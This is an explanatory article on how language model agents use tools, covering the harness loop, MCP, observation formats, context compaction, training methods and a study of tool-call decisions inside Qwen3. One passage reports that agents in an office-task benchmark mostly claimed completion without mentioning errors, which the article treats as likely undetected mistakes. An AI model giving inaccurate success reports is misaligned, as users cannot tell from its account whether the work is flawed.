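# Language model agents that browse, run code and query databases: how tools change what a model sees and does

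## How a language model is given tools

A language model agent is a software system in which a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, works on a task by requesting actions from other programs and continuing from the results. These programs are the agent's tools, and they typically search the web, run code or query databases. People use agents to write software, compile research reports and operate business systems.

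The language model in an agent handles only text and, in many current systems, images. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. The training data ends at a date called the knowledge cutoff, so the weights contain no information about later events. A model can still be in use long after its cutoff. Educated Guesswork's *Let's build a tool-using agent*, a programming tutorial, reproduces the text that one of OpenAI's open models received in March 2026, which lists the model's knowledge cutoff as June 2024.

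A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its weights alone. Anything else has to arrive in the context, which is all the text and images the model receives at one step. The model has no other memory, even of the conversation it is in. The tutorial shows this with a simple chatbot. A user typed that their shirt was blue, then asked what colour it was, and the model replied that it could not see what they were wearing, because the program had sent only the latest line. Once the program resent the whole conversation every time, the model answered correctly.

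In the lecture *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today's Agents*, Nathan Lambert, who teaches a course on training language models, gives two requests that show the limits of a model without tools. The first is "Who is the president today?" The answer may have changed since the model's knowledge cutoff, but a single web search would settle it. The second is to move all the research papers in a downloads folder into a different folder, with the dates in their names. The knowledge stored in a model's parameters can't accomplish this, because somebody or something has to change files on a disk.

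### The agent loop

The missing piece is an ordinary program around the model, the harness. It runs a loop:

1. The harness places descriptions of the available tools in the context, together with general instructions and the user's question.
2. The model generates text. That text may include a tool call, which names a tool and gives its arguments in a fixed format.
3. The harness detects the call and executes it, or passes it to another program that does. What comes back is the tool result.
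4. The harness adds the result to the context, sometimes in shortened form. The part that reaches the context is the observation.
5. The harness runs the model again on the longer context. When the model writes text with no tool call in it, the harness treats that text as the final answer and stops.

The model does not execute anything in step 3, and it has no connection to the search engine or the database. In Lambert's words, its "only power is emitting tokens". Educated Guesswork's agent illustrates this with a fake thermometer. The tool is described as returning the room temperature in degrees Celsius, but its code always returns 25. The model reported that the room was at 25°C, because the description and the number were all it received. A second tool, for turning on the heating, at first returned an empty string, and the model called it and then told the user that it had no access to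 any heating system.

The tutorial's complete agent takes fewer than 350 lines of code. Commercial harnesses also trim the context when it grows too long, restrict which files and websites the tools can touch, and start additional agents for parts of a job. These choices affect results, sometimes drastically, so a score for a model with tools is a score for that model in a particular harness. Lambert cites an NVIDIA experiment on SWE-bench Verified, a set of repair tasks from real software projects. Before any further training, the same model scored 34.6 in a harness whose conventions it already handled well and 3.8 in an unfamiliar one.

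### A worked example

Suppose the library service of an invented town, Harwick, has an agent with three tools. A staff member asks how many loans the libraries made per resident in 2025. To answer, the agent has to find the town's population on the web, get the number of loans from the library's database and divide the loans by the population.

The harness first assembles one block of text and sends it to the model. The block opens with an instruction: "You answer questions for Harwick library staff. Today is 5 December 2026." Three tool descriptions follow. `web_search(query)` returns the top results from the web. `run_sql(query)` runs a read-only query on the loans database, whose table `loans` has the columns `loan_id`, `branch` and `loan_date`. `run_python(code)` runs a program and returns what it prints. The block ends with the question: "How many loans per resident did our libraries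 make in 2025?"

This table holds everything that the model then writes and receives.

| Step | Reasoning the model writes | Action the model writes | Observation the model receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "I need the population and the number of loans. Population first." | `web_search(query="Harwick population 2025")` | "Harwick Statistics Office: 48,250 residents on 1 July 2025." |
| 2 | "Now the loans made in 2025." | `run_sql(query="SELECT COUNT(*) FROM loans WHERE loan_date BETWEEN '2025-01-01' AND '2025-12-31'")` | "312480" |
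| 3 | "Divide loans by residents." | `run_python(code="print(round(312480 / 48250, 2))")` | "6.48" |
| 4 | "I have the figure." | Final answer: "About 6.48 loans per resident (312,480 loans, 48,250 residents)." | None; the run ends |

At step 2 the model writes a line of SQL, the standard language for database queries, and generation stops. The harness recognises the line as a tool call and sends it to the database. The database performs the count, and the harness adds the six-digit result to the context. Without a harness, the query would have appeared on the screen as text but would not have run.

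The harness runs the model four times here, and each time the model starts from the full text so far. By step 3, that text includes the instructions, the question, both earlier calls and both observations. The model has to copy the two numbers from this text into the Python program. If it had miscopied a digit, the result would have been wrong even though Python divided correctly.

Real tool calls are a little harder to read than these. Most are written in JSON, a common text format for structured data, and each family of models has its own markers to separate a call from ordinary prose. Software between the harness and the model usually hides these differences.

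### The loop as a policy

Researchers describe the loop with notation from reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn by acting and receiving rewards. Let S be the opening instructions, tool descriptions included, and q the user's question. The history at the start is H_0 = (S, q). At step t the model generates some reasoning τ_t and an action a_t, which is either a tool call or the final answer:

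(τ_t, a_t) ∼ π(· | H_{t−1})

Here π is the policy, a probability distribution over what the model might write next given the history, and the sign ∼ marks a random draw from it. The observation o_t comes back and the history grows:

H_t = (H_{t−1}, τ_t, a_t, o_t)

The notation for the draw is that of *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), which describes a research agent from the Chinese company Alibaba. *DLLM-Searcher* (2026) likewise starts the history with the instructions and the question. A run ends at the step T where a_T is the final answer, and the full sequence is the trajectory. In the library example T is 4, and o_2 is the string "312480". (Letters vary between papers. Some use τ for the whole trajectory.)

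Reasoning and action play different parts. The model generates τ_t first and then a_t with τ_t already in front of it, so the policy factors into two:

π(τ_t, a_t | H_{t−1}) = π(τ_t | H_{t−1}) · π(a_t | H_{t−1}, τ_t)

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) use this split in their survey of agentic reasoning to separate internal computation from external action. Reasoning alone cannot change anything outside the context, so the model has to make a tool call, which the harness carries out.

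The observation does not come from π at all. *BACAM* (2026) gives the environment, meaning the tools and whatever lies behind them, a distribution of its own, which can be written o_t ∼ E(· | H_{t−1}, a_t). Given the starting history, the probability of a whole trajectory is then a product of contributions from both sides:

P(H_T | H_0) = ∏_{t=1}^{T} π(τ_t, a_t | H_{t−1}) · ∏_{t=1}^{T−1} E(o_t | H_{t−1}, a_t)

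So two runs on the same question can differ because the model sampled different tokens or because the web changed between runs. An error in one step can also affect the steps after it. If the model had typed "Harwich", a real port in Essex, at step 1, the search engine would have returned that town's population, and every later step would have followed logically from the wrong number.

Liu and colleagues add that the agent cannot see the true state of the environment, only its observations. The loans table might contain thousands of duplicate rows, but the model would still receive a six-digit count.

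The weights inside π stay fixed during a run and only H changes, so anything an agent learns about Harwick is lost when the run ends unless the harness saves it. H also can't grow without limit, because every model has a maximum context length. Alibaba's agent has a second mode for long tasks, in which the harness replaces the full history with the question, a running report and the latest action and observation.

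### Chatbots, retrieval pipelines, workflows and agents

People in the industry use "agent" loosely. Willison, in *Building effective agents*, complains that most people who use the word assume everyone else shares their definition. For this subject, the useful question is what determines the next step.

A plain chatbot receives the conversation and writes a reply, so in the notation above a_1 is already the final answer. Asked about loans per resident, it can guess from parametric knowledge or tell the librarian how to work it out. Granados (2026) describes the second case as one where the model lists the steps and the user carries them out.

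In a fixed retrieval pipeline, better known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection of documents using the user's question, pastes the best passages into the context and runs the model once. The search happens before the model writes anything, and the model cannot start another. Such a pipeline might well find Harwick's population, but it would find the number of loans only if one of the documents already contained it.

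In a scripted workflow, a programmer fixes the sequence of steps beforehand: search for the population, query the database, divide. A language model may help with a step, such as by writing the SQL, but its output does not decide which step comes next. Willison takes his definitions from Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of the AI company Anthropic, who describe workflows as following "pre-defined patterns" and say that in agents the models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage".

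If the population search returns nothing, the agent can try different words or look for a census page, while the workflow can only follow the steps its programmer wrote for that case, if any. But nobody can list in advance what the agent will do, so the workflow is probably the better choice for a routine monthly report on library loans. Hugging Face's *Workflow vs. Agent* compares a workflow to a script and an agent to a policy, and notes that many real systems mix them. For instance, a company might script its handling of customer complaints and use an agent only to investigate what went wrong.

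### Tool schemas and the Model Context Protocol

Developers can add a tool without retraining the model by describing it in the context. A model with general training in tool use can work from the description, which includes a name, a sentence or two of plain English, and a formal schema that lists the tool's arguments, their types and which are required. For example, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes a tool named `execute_sql` with two required text arguments, the query and the region in which to run it.

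Lambert uses the term function calling only for tool use in which the arguments must fit a declared schema. The schema lets the harness reject a malformed call before running it. Many production systems also restrict the model's choice of tokens so that it can produce only valid JSON. In code execution, the tool is a programming language, which Lambert calls the most general tool because a program can do almost anything.

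A call is valid in this sense if its form matches the schema, so a query for the wrong year's loans can be as valid as one for the right year's. In Educated Guesswork's tutorial, the thermometer tool required a room name, which the user had not given. In some runs the model asked which room the user meant. In others it filled in "living room", which satisfied the schema but had no basis in what the user had typed.

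Schemas describe tools, but for years each application needed its own code to connect to each service. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to standardise that connection. The owner of a database or a calendar writes one MCP server for it, and any application that supports the protocol can then use it. The application, called the host, sends the server a `tools/list` request and gets back the tools' names, descriptions and schemas. To use a tool, it sends `tools/call` with a name and arguments, and the server returns content and an error flag. Model Context Protocol documentation specifies that the full conversation history stays with the host, so Harwick's database server would receive the SQL query but not the librarian's question.

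MCP makes no difference to the model. The harness merges the tools of every server with its own into a single list, and Educated Guesswork observes that another protocol could replace MCP without any change to the model. The latest revision does, however, give the model one extra task. Model Context Protocol (2026), the July announcement of that revision, explains that the protocol no longer keeps sessions, so a server cannot rely on the connection to link one call to the next. For example, a server that opens a shopping basket returns an identifier as text, and the model has to copy it into each later call. The maintainers prefer this to hidden session state because the identifier is in the context, where the model can pass it from one tool to another.

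### A short history

Early experiments with tools used models that are now long obsolete. In December 2021, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a text-only web browser. The model wrote commands such as "Search", "Scrolled down" and "Quote", and the environment ignored any other text as an invalid action. The researchers collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the same browser, and human judges preferred the best model's answers to the demonstrators' own 56% of the time. In October 2022, *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues) alternated written reasoning with actions in one sequence, which gave rise to today's notation of thought, action and observation. It did this with a handful of examples in the prompt and no change to the model's weights. ReAct scored 60.9% on a fact-checking test, against 56.3% for reasoning alone, but 27.4% against 29.4% on questions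 that needed several Wikipedia pages. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later traced the method's success in planning tasks to how closely the examples resembled the test problems, and found no benefit from the interleaving itself. This is a serious objection to ReAct as a prompting technique, but it matters less for the loop, which developers kept and began to train models for.

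In *Toolformer* (2023), Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues trained a model to place calls to a calculator or a search engine in the middle of a sentence. When the model wrote an arrow symbol, the program running it paused generation, ran the call and inserted the response. In June 2023, OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* turned the idea into a commercial feature. Developers described functions in JSON Schema, and models trained for this replied with matching arguments. In one example, a model converts a question about a customer's orders into a database query. Willison remarked that day that this was effectively ReAct. The next large change came in 2025 with OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that generates a long stretch of working before it answers. It could call tools during that working, and Lambert, in *Tool Use and Function Calling*, describes o3 as a step-change in multi-step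 tool use.

### Agents in late 2026

Programming is the most visible use of tools today. A coding agent such as Claude Code or Cursor reads files, edits them and runs the tests, making many tool calls within one user request. Lambert also lists research agents that compile reports from the web, agents that operate a computer, and assistants inside office software. Some runs contain two calls and others two hundred. The developers of Kimi K3, an open model from July 2026, trained it in imitation versions of Gmail and Slack, where a single run could span thousands of calls.

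Good figures on how many people use agents are hard to find. MCP's maintainers reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits in July 2026, but automated systems download such packages constantly, so the number is better evidence of how widely developers have built on the protocol than of how many people use it. The same announcement includes a more useful figure from Honeycomb, whose software lets engineers query data about their running systems. Its director of AI strategy said that agents now make nearly 20% of all monthly interactive queries there. Supabase, which hosts databases, plans to use a new feature of the protocol so that its tools can ask the user to confirm a query that would delete data before running it.

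## What the model sees of the world

In the library example, the database returned one number and the harness passed it on unchanged. Most tool results are much longer, and the harness alters them before running the model again. It may cut them short, strip out the formatting or turn a web page into a picture. Only this altered version, called the observation, reaches the context.

Suppose a Harwick librarian asks the agent for a list of all overdue books. Four things then need separating:

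- The state of the world is which books are really still out. A reader may have dropped one of them in the returns box this morning.
- The tool result is what the database returns, say 2,140 rows. The book in the returns box is among them, because nobody has scanned it yet.
- The observation is what the harness inserts into the context, say the first 100 rows.
- The model's parametric knowledge probably includes what "overdue" means in a library, and nothing about these books.

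In symbols, let x_t be the state of the world when the harness runs the call a_t. The tool g returns a result r_t = g(x_t, a_t), and the harness applies a conversion h to it:

o_t = h(r_t) = h(g(x_t, a_t))

The distribution E in the previous section combines both steps. *HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents on hospital paperwork, also writes them as a single function from the state to "a partial view" of it. Liu and colleagues criticize standard approaches for often conflating an agent's context with the state of its environment.

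A file can be on an agent's disk without being in its context. *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, has agents answer questions about scientific images. In one run, GPT-6 Astra enlarged an image fourfold at turn 3 and opened the result at turn 4. The published record labels the file at turn 3 "Created, not yet viewed". Logs can also mislead developers about what the model saw. *Tactile* (2026) describes software for agents that operate a computer, which keeps a full record of each screen outside the context for debugging. A developer who reads that record may find a button that the model never received.

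Two agents with the same model and the same task can receive different observations because the harness determines h. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), a paper on identifying web agents from their behaviour, gives the example of a button below the visible part of a page. An agent that works from screenshots has to scroll down to find the button, while one that works from the page's underlying structure may have it in context from the start.

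### Search results and full pages

A search tool typically returns a title, an address and a snippet for each hit. The snippet is a sentence or two that the search engine selected because it matches the query. In the library example, the snippet gave 48,250 residents on 1 July 2025, and the agent then queried the database without opening the page. The full page might have said that the figure was provisional or covered the whole district, but the agent would have needed another call to read it.

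A model that opens a page may not receive all of it. Harnesses often cut long pages at a fixed length, and some have a second model extract the passages that look relevant. Converting a page to plain text also breaks up tables, so a number can lose its column heading. The conversion may also keep text that a human visitor would not see, such as a collapsed menu or white letters on a white background.

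Tool results usually don't show when a page was retrieved. A search engine works from stored copies of pages, which may be weeks old, and the harness may keep its own copies. Unless the search engine or the harness adds a date, the model receives old and new population figures in the same form.

### Screenshots, page source and accessibility trees

An agent that operates websites or desktop software can receive the screen in three main forms. A screenshot is a picture of it. The page source is the HTML code from which a browser builds the page. An accessibility tree is a list of the elements on the screen with their roles and names, which browsers and operating systems produce for screen readers, the programs that read interfaces aloud to blind people. *TimeWarp* (2026) sets the three side by side for an early Wikipedia home page. One link on it looks like this:

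| Form | What the model receives | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Page source | `<a bid="7" href="/" visible="">HomePage</a>` | How the finished page looks |
| Accessibility tree | `link 'HomePage', clickable, visible` | The link's address, and most of the layout |
| Screenshot | The word "HomePage" as pixels | The address, and everything outside the visible area |

The `bid` is a number for the element, which the model can use in a tool call to say what it wants to click.

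Page source contains the most detail. *VACP* (2026), a proposal for connecting agents to interactive charts, points out that the source can include exact data values and positions that an image cannot convey. But the source is very long: in *Building Browser Agents* (2025), a form field labelled "Total Weight (kg)" takes more than 100 lines of HTML and only a few lines of accessibility tree.

The tree, in turn, depends on the labels that developers wrote. An icon with no name reaches the model as a button with no stated purpose. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (2026) examined collections of app screens used to develop computer-using agents. In the newer collection, about 43% of the elements needing a description had none. Among input controls, 73% had no name, or 69% if hint text counts as one. Some of the unlabelled elements are decorative images that need no label, and others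 have readable text next to them, so 43% probably overstates how much an agent would miss.

The harness then edits the tree. *Region4Web* (2026) describes how BrowserGym, a common framework for web agents, removes wrapper elements that have no properties of their own. Those wrappers often group related items, and removing them leaves one flat list. On a library page with three books and three "Reserve" buttons, the model might have to work out from the order alone which button belongs to which book. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) used two versions of the tree for the same shop-management page. The richer one records that the button "All Store Views" opens a menu, while the simpler one gives only the button's name. The simpler tree is much shorter, which was the reason for making it.

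Such edits can affect whether the agent succeeds. In *A11y-Compressor* (2026), the agent completed 15.6% of its desktop tasks with a plain version of the tree. It completed 20.7% with a version that removed repetition, grouped related elements and marked pop-up windows. But with grouping alone, or pop-up marking alone, it completed 13.4%, less than with the plain version, so it is hard to predict which edits will help.

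Screenshots need no cooperation from developers, which is why *OS-Omni* (2026), a test that spans desktop, phone and web software, uses only screenshots in its main results. But the model then has to read text from pixels. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) gave models the same questions as ordinary text and as images of text. One strong model's accuracy was 3.1 points lower overall on the images. The loss was 7.7 points when the type was small (9-point), as it often is in spreadsheets, and almost nothing when the type was large and in a standard font.

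Many systems combine a screenshot with a tree. This helps only where a usable tree exists, and remote desktops and custom-drawn graphics often don't have one. Bedi and colleagues gave some of their agents a tree with a stable identifier for every element, but note that real hospital and insurance systems typically don't expose them.

### Program output and database rows

When the model runs a program, it receives what the program prints and, if the program crashes, the error text, but not the program's variables. In the library example, the Python code printed 6.48. Without the `print` command, Python would have done the same division, but the observation would have been empty. Error text is often more useful because it usually names the line that failed. As with long pages, a harness that keeps only the beginning and end of long output will drop a warning in the middle.

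Program output can also describe things the model has not looked at. In the *VIALS-AA* run, GPT-6 Astra's first command listed the files in a folder and printed the image's dimensions, 412 by 409 pixels. The model received the image itself one turn later.

With a database, the model normally starts from the schema, the list of tables and columns. A schema rarely explains what the columns mean. Harwick's `loan_date` might be the day a reader borrowed a book or the day they last renewed it, and the two would give different totals for 2025. The rows are exact, but the harness often passes only some of them to the model. If it doesn't state the full number, 100 rows out of 2,140 look like a complete list, which can lead to false answers. A query that counts in the database avoids this problem, but the model then sees only the total and none of the records behind it.

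The result also describes the database as it was when the query ran. If the agent writes its answer an hour later, the number in the context is an hour old, and the text "312480" doesn't show its age.

### Shortening and summarising earlier observations

In long runs, harnesses often shorten the history well before it reaches the maximum context length, because models become less accurate as the context grows, even when everything relevant is still in it. *Slipstream* (2026) cites measured losses of 13.9% to 85% from this effect.

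One remedy is to delete old tool results. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested a method that keeps each old call's tool name and arguments but replaces its output with "Old tool result content cleared". In Harwick, the context would still show that the agent had counted the loans, but the number would be gone.

The usual remedy is compaction, in which a language model summarizes the run so far and the harness starts a fresh context from that summary. According to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both do this. From then on, the context contains the summary of the earlier tool results instead of the results themselves.

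In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much an agent's performance drops when a summary replaces its history, using 200 tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts. They stopped a successful run a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through and had one of twelve models compress the history to about a tenth of its length. The agent then continued from the summary, with no more actions than the original run had needed from that point. It finished 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with summaries by the best model, Claude Opus 5.

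These figures are for a harsh version of compaction. It keeps only a tenth of the original length, and the limit on actions means a slow continuation counts as a failure. More than nine in ten of the failed continuations ran out of actions, often after repeating work the agent had already done.

The loss also depended on the task. In web research, success fell from 52.9% when the interruption came early to 34.6% when it came late. In programming, it rose from 64.0% to 86.1%. Chen and colleagues attribute this difference to where progress is stored. A programming agent's edits are in files it can reopen, while a research agent's findings exist only in its context. To check this, they also restarted the agent with no history or summary. It solved 71.9% of the programming tasks when given the files as they stood three-quarters of the way through, compared with 15.6% when given the original files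 and the same number of remaining actions. In web research, the late restart without a summary succeeded only 7.4% of the time.

Summaries can add errors as well as leave things out. One question in the set asked the agent to name a girls' school that had merged with a boys' school in the 1990s to form a school with a Latin name. A search result described Emmanuel College in Warrnambool, Australia, which fitted two of the clues but conflicted with two others, including the Latin name ("Emmanuel" is Hebrew). In the original run, the agent did not accept it and kept searching until it found the right school. But one model's summary put the college under the heading "Answer Identified", and the agent that continued from that summary submitted the wrong school within two actions. All twelve summaries also treated the town as a gold-rush town, as if this were part of the question, when the phrase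 came from the agent's own search queries.

Salle and colleagues found much less damage to task scores. They ran agents on long programming and research tasks. Starting compaction at 160,000 tokens rather than 380,000 made no measurable difference for the two models with contexts of about a million tokens. An older model with a smaller context did worse on one of the three tests when compaction started early. The agents kept their work in files, which fits the explanation by Chen and colleagues.

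The summaries lost instructions. One set of tasks came with three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three and the tenth left out about two, even though the summarization prompt included an instruction to keep constraints. In 44 real programming sessions, summaries dropped 6% of users' statements about what to build, but about 36% of their instructions on how to work and 37% of those on what to leave alone. An agent can often work out what to build from the half-built software, but if a summary omits a user's instruction such as "don't touch the payments code", the agent can't recover it from the files.

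### The Artificial Analysis office study

Most agents can receive the same information in several forms, which makes it difficult to tell how much any one form limits them. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (December 2026) tested agents that received documents only as screenshots. The agents worked on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, with no accessibility tree, no text from inside the documents and no direct access to the files. Page source would have been little help, because these programs draw much of their interface as a graphic.

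Each task consisted of a short brief and some Office files to edit. The agents could click, type, scroll and switch tabs, usually for up to 120 turns. A program that used no AI then checked the saved files item by item and gave partial credit.

GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98%, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 97%. Most of the points these four models lost were on two tasks that required following a drawn line. On the other 50 tasks, they all scored between 99.5% and 100%.

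Artificial Analysis then ran the same tasks without the browser. The models got the files and three tools, for running code, viewing an image and finishing the task. The top models scored only 2 to 3 points higher than they had with browser screenshots, but at a half to a third of the cost. An attempt by Opus cost $0.94 with code and $2.90 in the browser.

The remaining errors came mostly from reading. Artificial Analysis audited the points that seven models lost and attributed 48% to 100% of each model's losses to misreading the screen. Five models, including Terra and Opus, lost no points to clicking, typing or saving. Trying again often didn't help. For four of the models, 29% to 54% of the losses were on items that the model got wrong in every attempt.

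The agents rarely reported these errors. Of 400 finished attempts that lost points, including some by weaker models, 349 (87%) ended with a report that the work was done and no mention of any limitation. The prompt told agents to finish once they believed the work was complete, so an agent that had misread a number without noticing would naturally report success. The figure is therefore better evidence of undetected mistakes than of concealment. Either way, a user can't tell from the final report whether the file is flawed.

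### Whether an agent perceives a cell it misreads

We naturally say that these agents perceive a spreadsheet, and a misread cell is a good test of whether that word fits. Suppose a cell contains 1386, but an agent working from a screenshot with small type copies it into a report as 1336. With a code tool, the agent could have retrieved the exact value with one line of Python.

On a workable definition, an agent perceives a fact about the world if changing that fact would change the observation, and the changed observation would change what the model writes. The agent with Educated Guesswork's fake thermometer did not perceive the room's temperature, since the thermometer returned 25 whatever the temperature was. The agent that misread the cell perceived its contents in part. It would presumably have written something else if the cell had been empty or had contained 9, but it would have written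 the same thing if the cell had really contained 1336. So it perceived the number's approximate size, but not its third digit.

On this definition, perception comes in degrees and is a property of the model and the harness together. With code, the same model would have read the digits more precisely but missed other information. A program that reads stored values gets 6.4763 where the screen shows 6.48, but it misses the red background that a colleague used to mark the figure as an estimate.

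Viewing an image more times does not always help a model read it correctly. One *VIALS-AA* question requires reading the molecular weight of a faint protein spot from a scale at the side of a laboratory image. Grok 4.7 viewed versions of the image 20 times and answered 50 to 70 kilodaltons, apparently because it used the position of the label printed beside the spot. Claude Sonnet 5.5 measured the pixels with code, which put the label at about 53 and the spot at 48.7, and gave the correct range of 40 to 50. GPT-6 Astra gave the same answer after viewing the original and one enlargement, without measuring anything.

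A wrong answer is also weak evidence of misreading. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same questions as text and as images, and found that changing only the font could move accuracy by up to 38 points. Yet when two of the models simply transcribed text in the worst font, a handwriting style, they got only 0.9% to 6.1% of the words wrong. Most of the models wrote far shorter answers to images and skipped the step-by-step working, which Sun and colleagues consider the main cause of the gap between text and image accuracy. Most of the seven were small open models, so the numbers may not apply to the agents in the office study. With any model, though, a separate transcription can help show whether a wrong answer came from misreading.

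Saying that an agent "perceives" something in this sense doesn't imply that it has experiences or that it can tell a good reading from a bad one. Once the model has written 1336, later steps build on that number. Nothing in the context marks it as doubtful, so an agent with a code tool might never use the tool to check the cell.

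## How models learn and decide to call tools

Whether an agent uses a tool to check a doubtful number depends on what its context contains and on how developers trained the model.

### Prompting, examples and rewards

*Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) divides the methods for getting a model to use tools into three groups.

The simplest way to get a model to call tools is to prompt it, as in ReAct, without changing its weights. But the instructions take up context in every run, and agents built this way are often unreliable on long tasks.

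A second method is supervised fine-tuning on example trajectories. Developers collect runs by people or by a stronger model, then adjust the weights to make the text in those runs more probable. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3 models on runs in which one of OpenAI's open models solved maths problems with Python. They kept the problems that this teacher solved much more often with Python than without it. A small student model trained on these scored 75.0% on a maths competition, against 69.6% for one trained on randomly chosen problems. But early in training, a larger student called Python more and more often while its accuracy fell, and the calls began to help only later.

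The third method is reinforcement learning on outcomes. The model attempts each task several times, a program scores the final answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the text of the successful runs. In *Search-R1* (2025), Jin, Zeng and colleagues gave a reward of 1 if the answer matched the reference exactly and 0 otherwise. The prompt set no limit on the number of searches, and the searches themselves earned no reward. On average, the two trained models scored 41% and 20% higher, in relative terms, than retrieval pipelines and similar methods.

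A common version of this method compares runs on the same question. If run i earns reward r_i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean of all r) / (standard deviation of all r)

Suppose the Harwick agent attempts the loans question four times and gets it right once. The correct run has an advantage of 1.73, and each of the others has −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token the model wrote in the correct run and lowers the probability of the tokens it wrote in the other three. If the correct run included a pointless web search, training reinforces that search as strongly as the database query.

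Developers often combine these methods. Cheng and colleagues used fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, and found that the reinforcement learning collapsed if the fine-tuning had been too short or too long.

### Why training leaves out the tool results

In the library example, the model wrote the SQL query, but "312480" came from the database. During training, developers usually exclude tool results like this one from the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. For example trajectories, the loss is

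L = − Σ m_i log p(y_i | y_1, …, y_{i−1}) / Σ m_i

where y_i is the i-th token, and m_i is 1 if the model wrote that token and 0 if the harness inserted it. This is called masking. The masked tokens remain in the context, so the model still learns what to write after reading "312480". It does not learn to produce "312480" itself.

In reinforcement learning, for example, the mask prevents a reward for a correct answer from also raising the probability of the database's output, which the model didn't choose. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, tells developers to build the mask piece by piece as the trajectory grows and to have the program check it, because the masking rule is easy to get wrong in code.

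The consequences of skipping the mask vary. *Tool-Star* (2025) trained a model to use several tools, and its reward quickly collapsed without the mask, although earlier experiments with a single tool had not shown this collapse. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) left tool results in the loss during fine-tuning only. They fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on 50,000 command-line sessions, then gave them ordinary reinforcement learning. The smaller model solved 7.2% of a set of command-line tasks on a single attempt, compared with 5.6% for a version trained with the mask. The larger one did slightly worse than the version trained with the mask on single attempts (11.0% against 12.3%) but solved more tasks with sixteen attempts at each (27.0% against 23.6%).

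Zhang and colleagues think predicting a command's output helps the model retain its knowledge of what commands do. But in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained agents to predict observations that did not match the actions, and the agents still solved a wider range of tasks afterwards. So some of the benefit may come from the extra training itself.

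### Finding the call-or-answer decision inside a model

At each step the model either starts a tool call or writes ordinary text. In some models this call-or-answer decision comes down to a single token. Qwen3 models open every tool call with a special marker. With their thinking mode off, the probability of a call is therefore the probability that the marker comes first:

P(call | H) = π(marker | H)

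In October 2026, Gong, Han and colleagues studied the decision to call a tool inside Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* They gave the model a tool for writing files and pairs of prompts that differed in one verb. One prompt might begin "Save the function body in solve.py" and the other "Explore the function body in solve.py". Verbs such as "save", "write" and "build" led to a call, while "explore", "discuss" and "study" led to a text reply. They kept only the 500 pairs in which the verb changed the decision, and set aside 200 of them for testing.

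As the model processes a prompt, each of its 36 layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Activation patching means running the model on one prompt while replacing some of its activations with those recorded on another. If the output then changes to what the other prompt produced, the replaced activations carry information that the decision depends on.

Gong and colleagues patched one layer and one token position at a time. At layer 24, on the last token of the prompt, the patch turned every "explore"-type test prompt into a call. They then took the difference between the two prompts' activations at that place and averaged it over the 300 training pairs:

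μ = mean of (activations on the "save" prompt − activations on the "explore" prompt)

Adding μ to the activations on the "explore" prompts raised the share that produced a call from 0% to 100%, and subtracting it on the "save" prompts lowered the share from 100% to 0%. μ therefore controls the first token, at least on prompts like those used to derive it.

Gong and colleagues also tested μ on requests for a web search, an SQL query and an email, with 100 pairs for each. They adjusted the vector's length for each kind of task but kept its direction. It again switched every decision, from calling a tool to not calling one and the reverse, while a random vector of the same length switched none. Subtracting μ also stopped 93.1% of calls on requests with no action verb, such as sentences beginning "I haven't gotten to".

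The effect was weaker in long trajectories from a simulated telephone company's customer service, with 16 to 43 tools and at least 5,000 tokens of context. Subtracting μ suppressed 36.7% of the calls the model would otherwise have made, and adding it induced calls at 70.0% of the points where the model would have written text. Random vectors suppressed 1.5% of calls and induced none. So the same direction still affects tool calls in a realistic run, but the model's decision also depends on other things.

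Gong and colleagues also removed parts of the system prompt to find the source of the model's tendency to call tools. The table gives the average probability of a call on 200 test tasks. The format template tells the model how to write a call, and the neutral verbs were words like "handle" and "process".

| System prompt | Neutral verb | "Explore"-type verb |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 84.9% | 0.4% |
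| Without the tool description | 95.2% | 41.1% |
| Without the format template | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| Format template alone | 100.0% | 99.5% |

In the last row, the model almost always started a call, even though it had only instructions for writing one and no description of any tool. It did need a task, since greetings and unrelated questions led to no calls even with the complete system prompt.

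This changes the meaning of μ. The prompt already makes a call likely, and most of the difference comes from "explore" suppressing calls rather than "save" triggering them. When Gong and colleagues disabled five internal features that work against calling, the call rate on "explore"-type prompts rose from 3.0% to 25.5%. The verb's effect also depends on the tool. "Review" led to a call 4% of the time with the file-writing tool and 100% of the time with a tool for submitting reviews.

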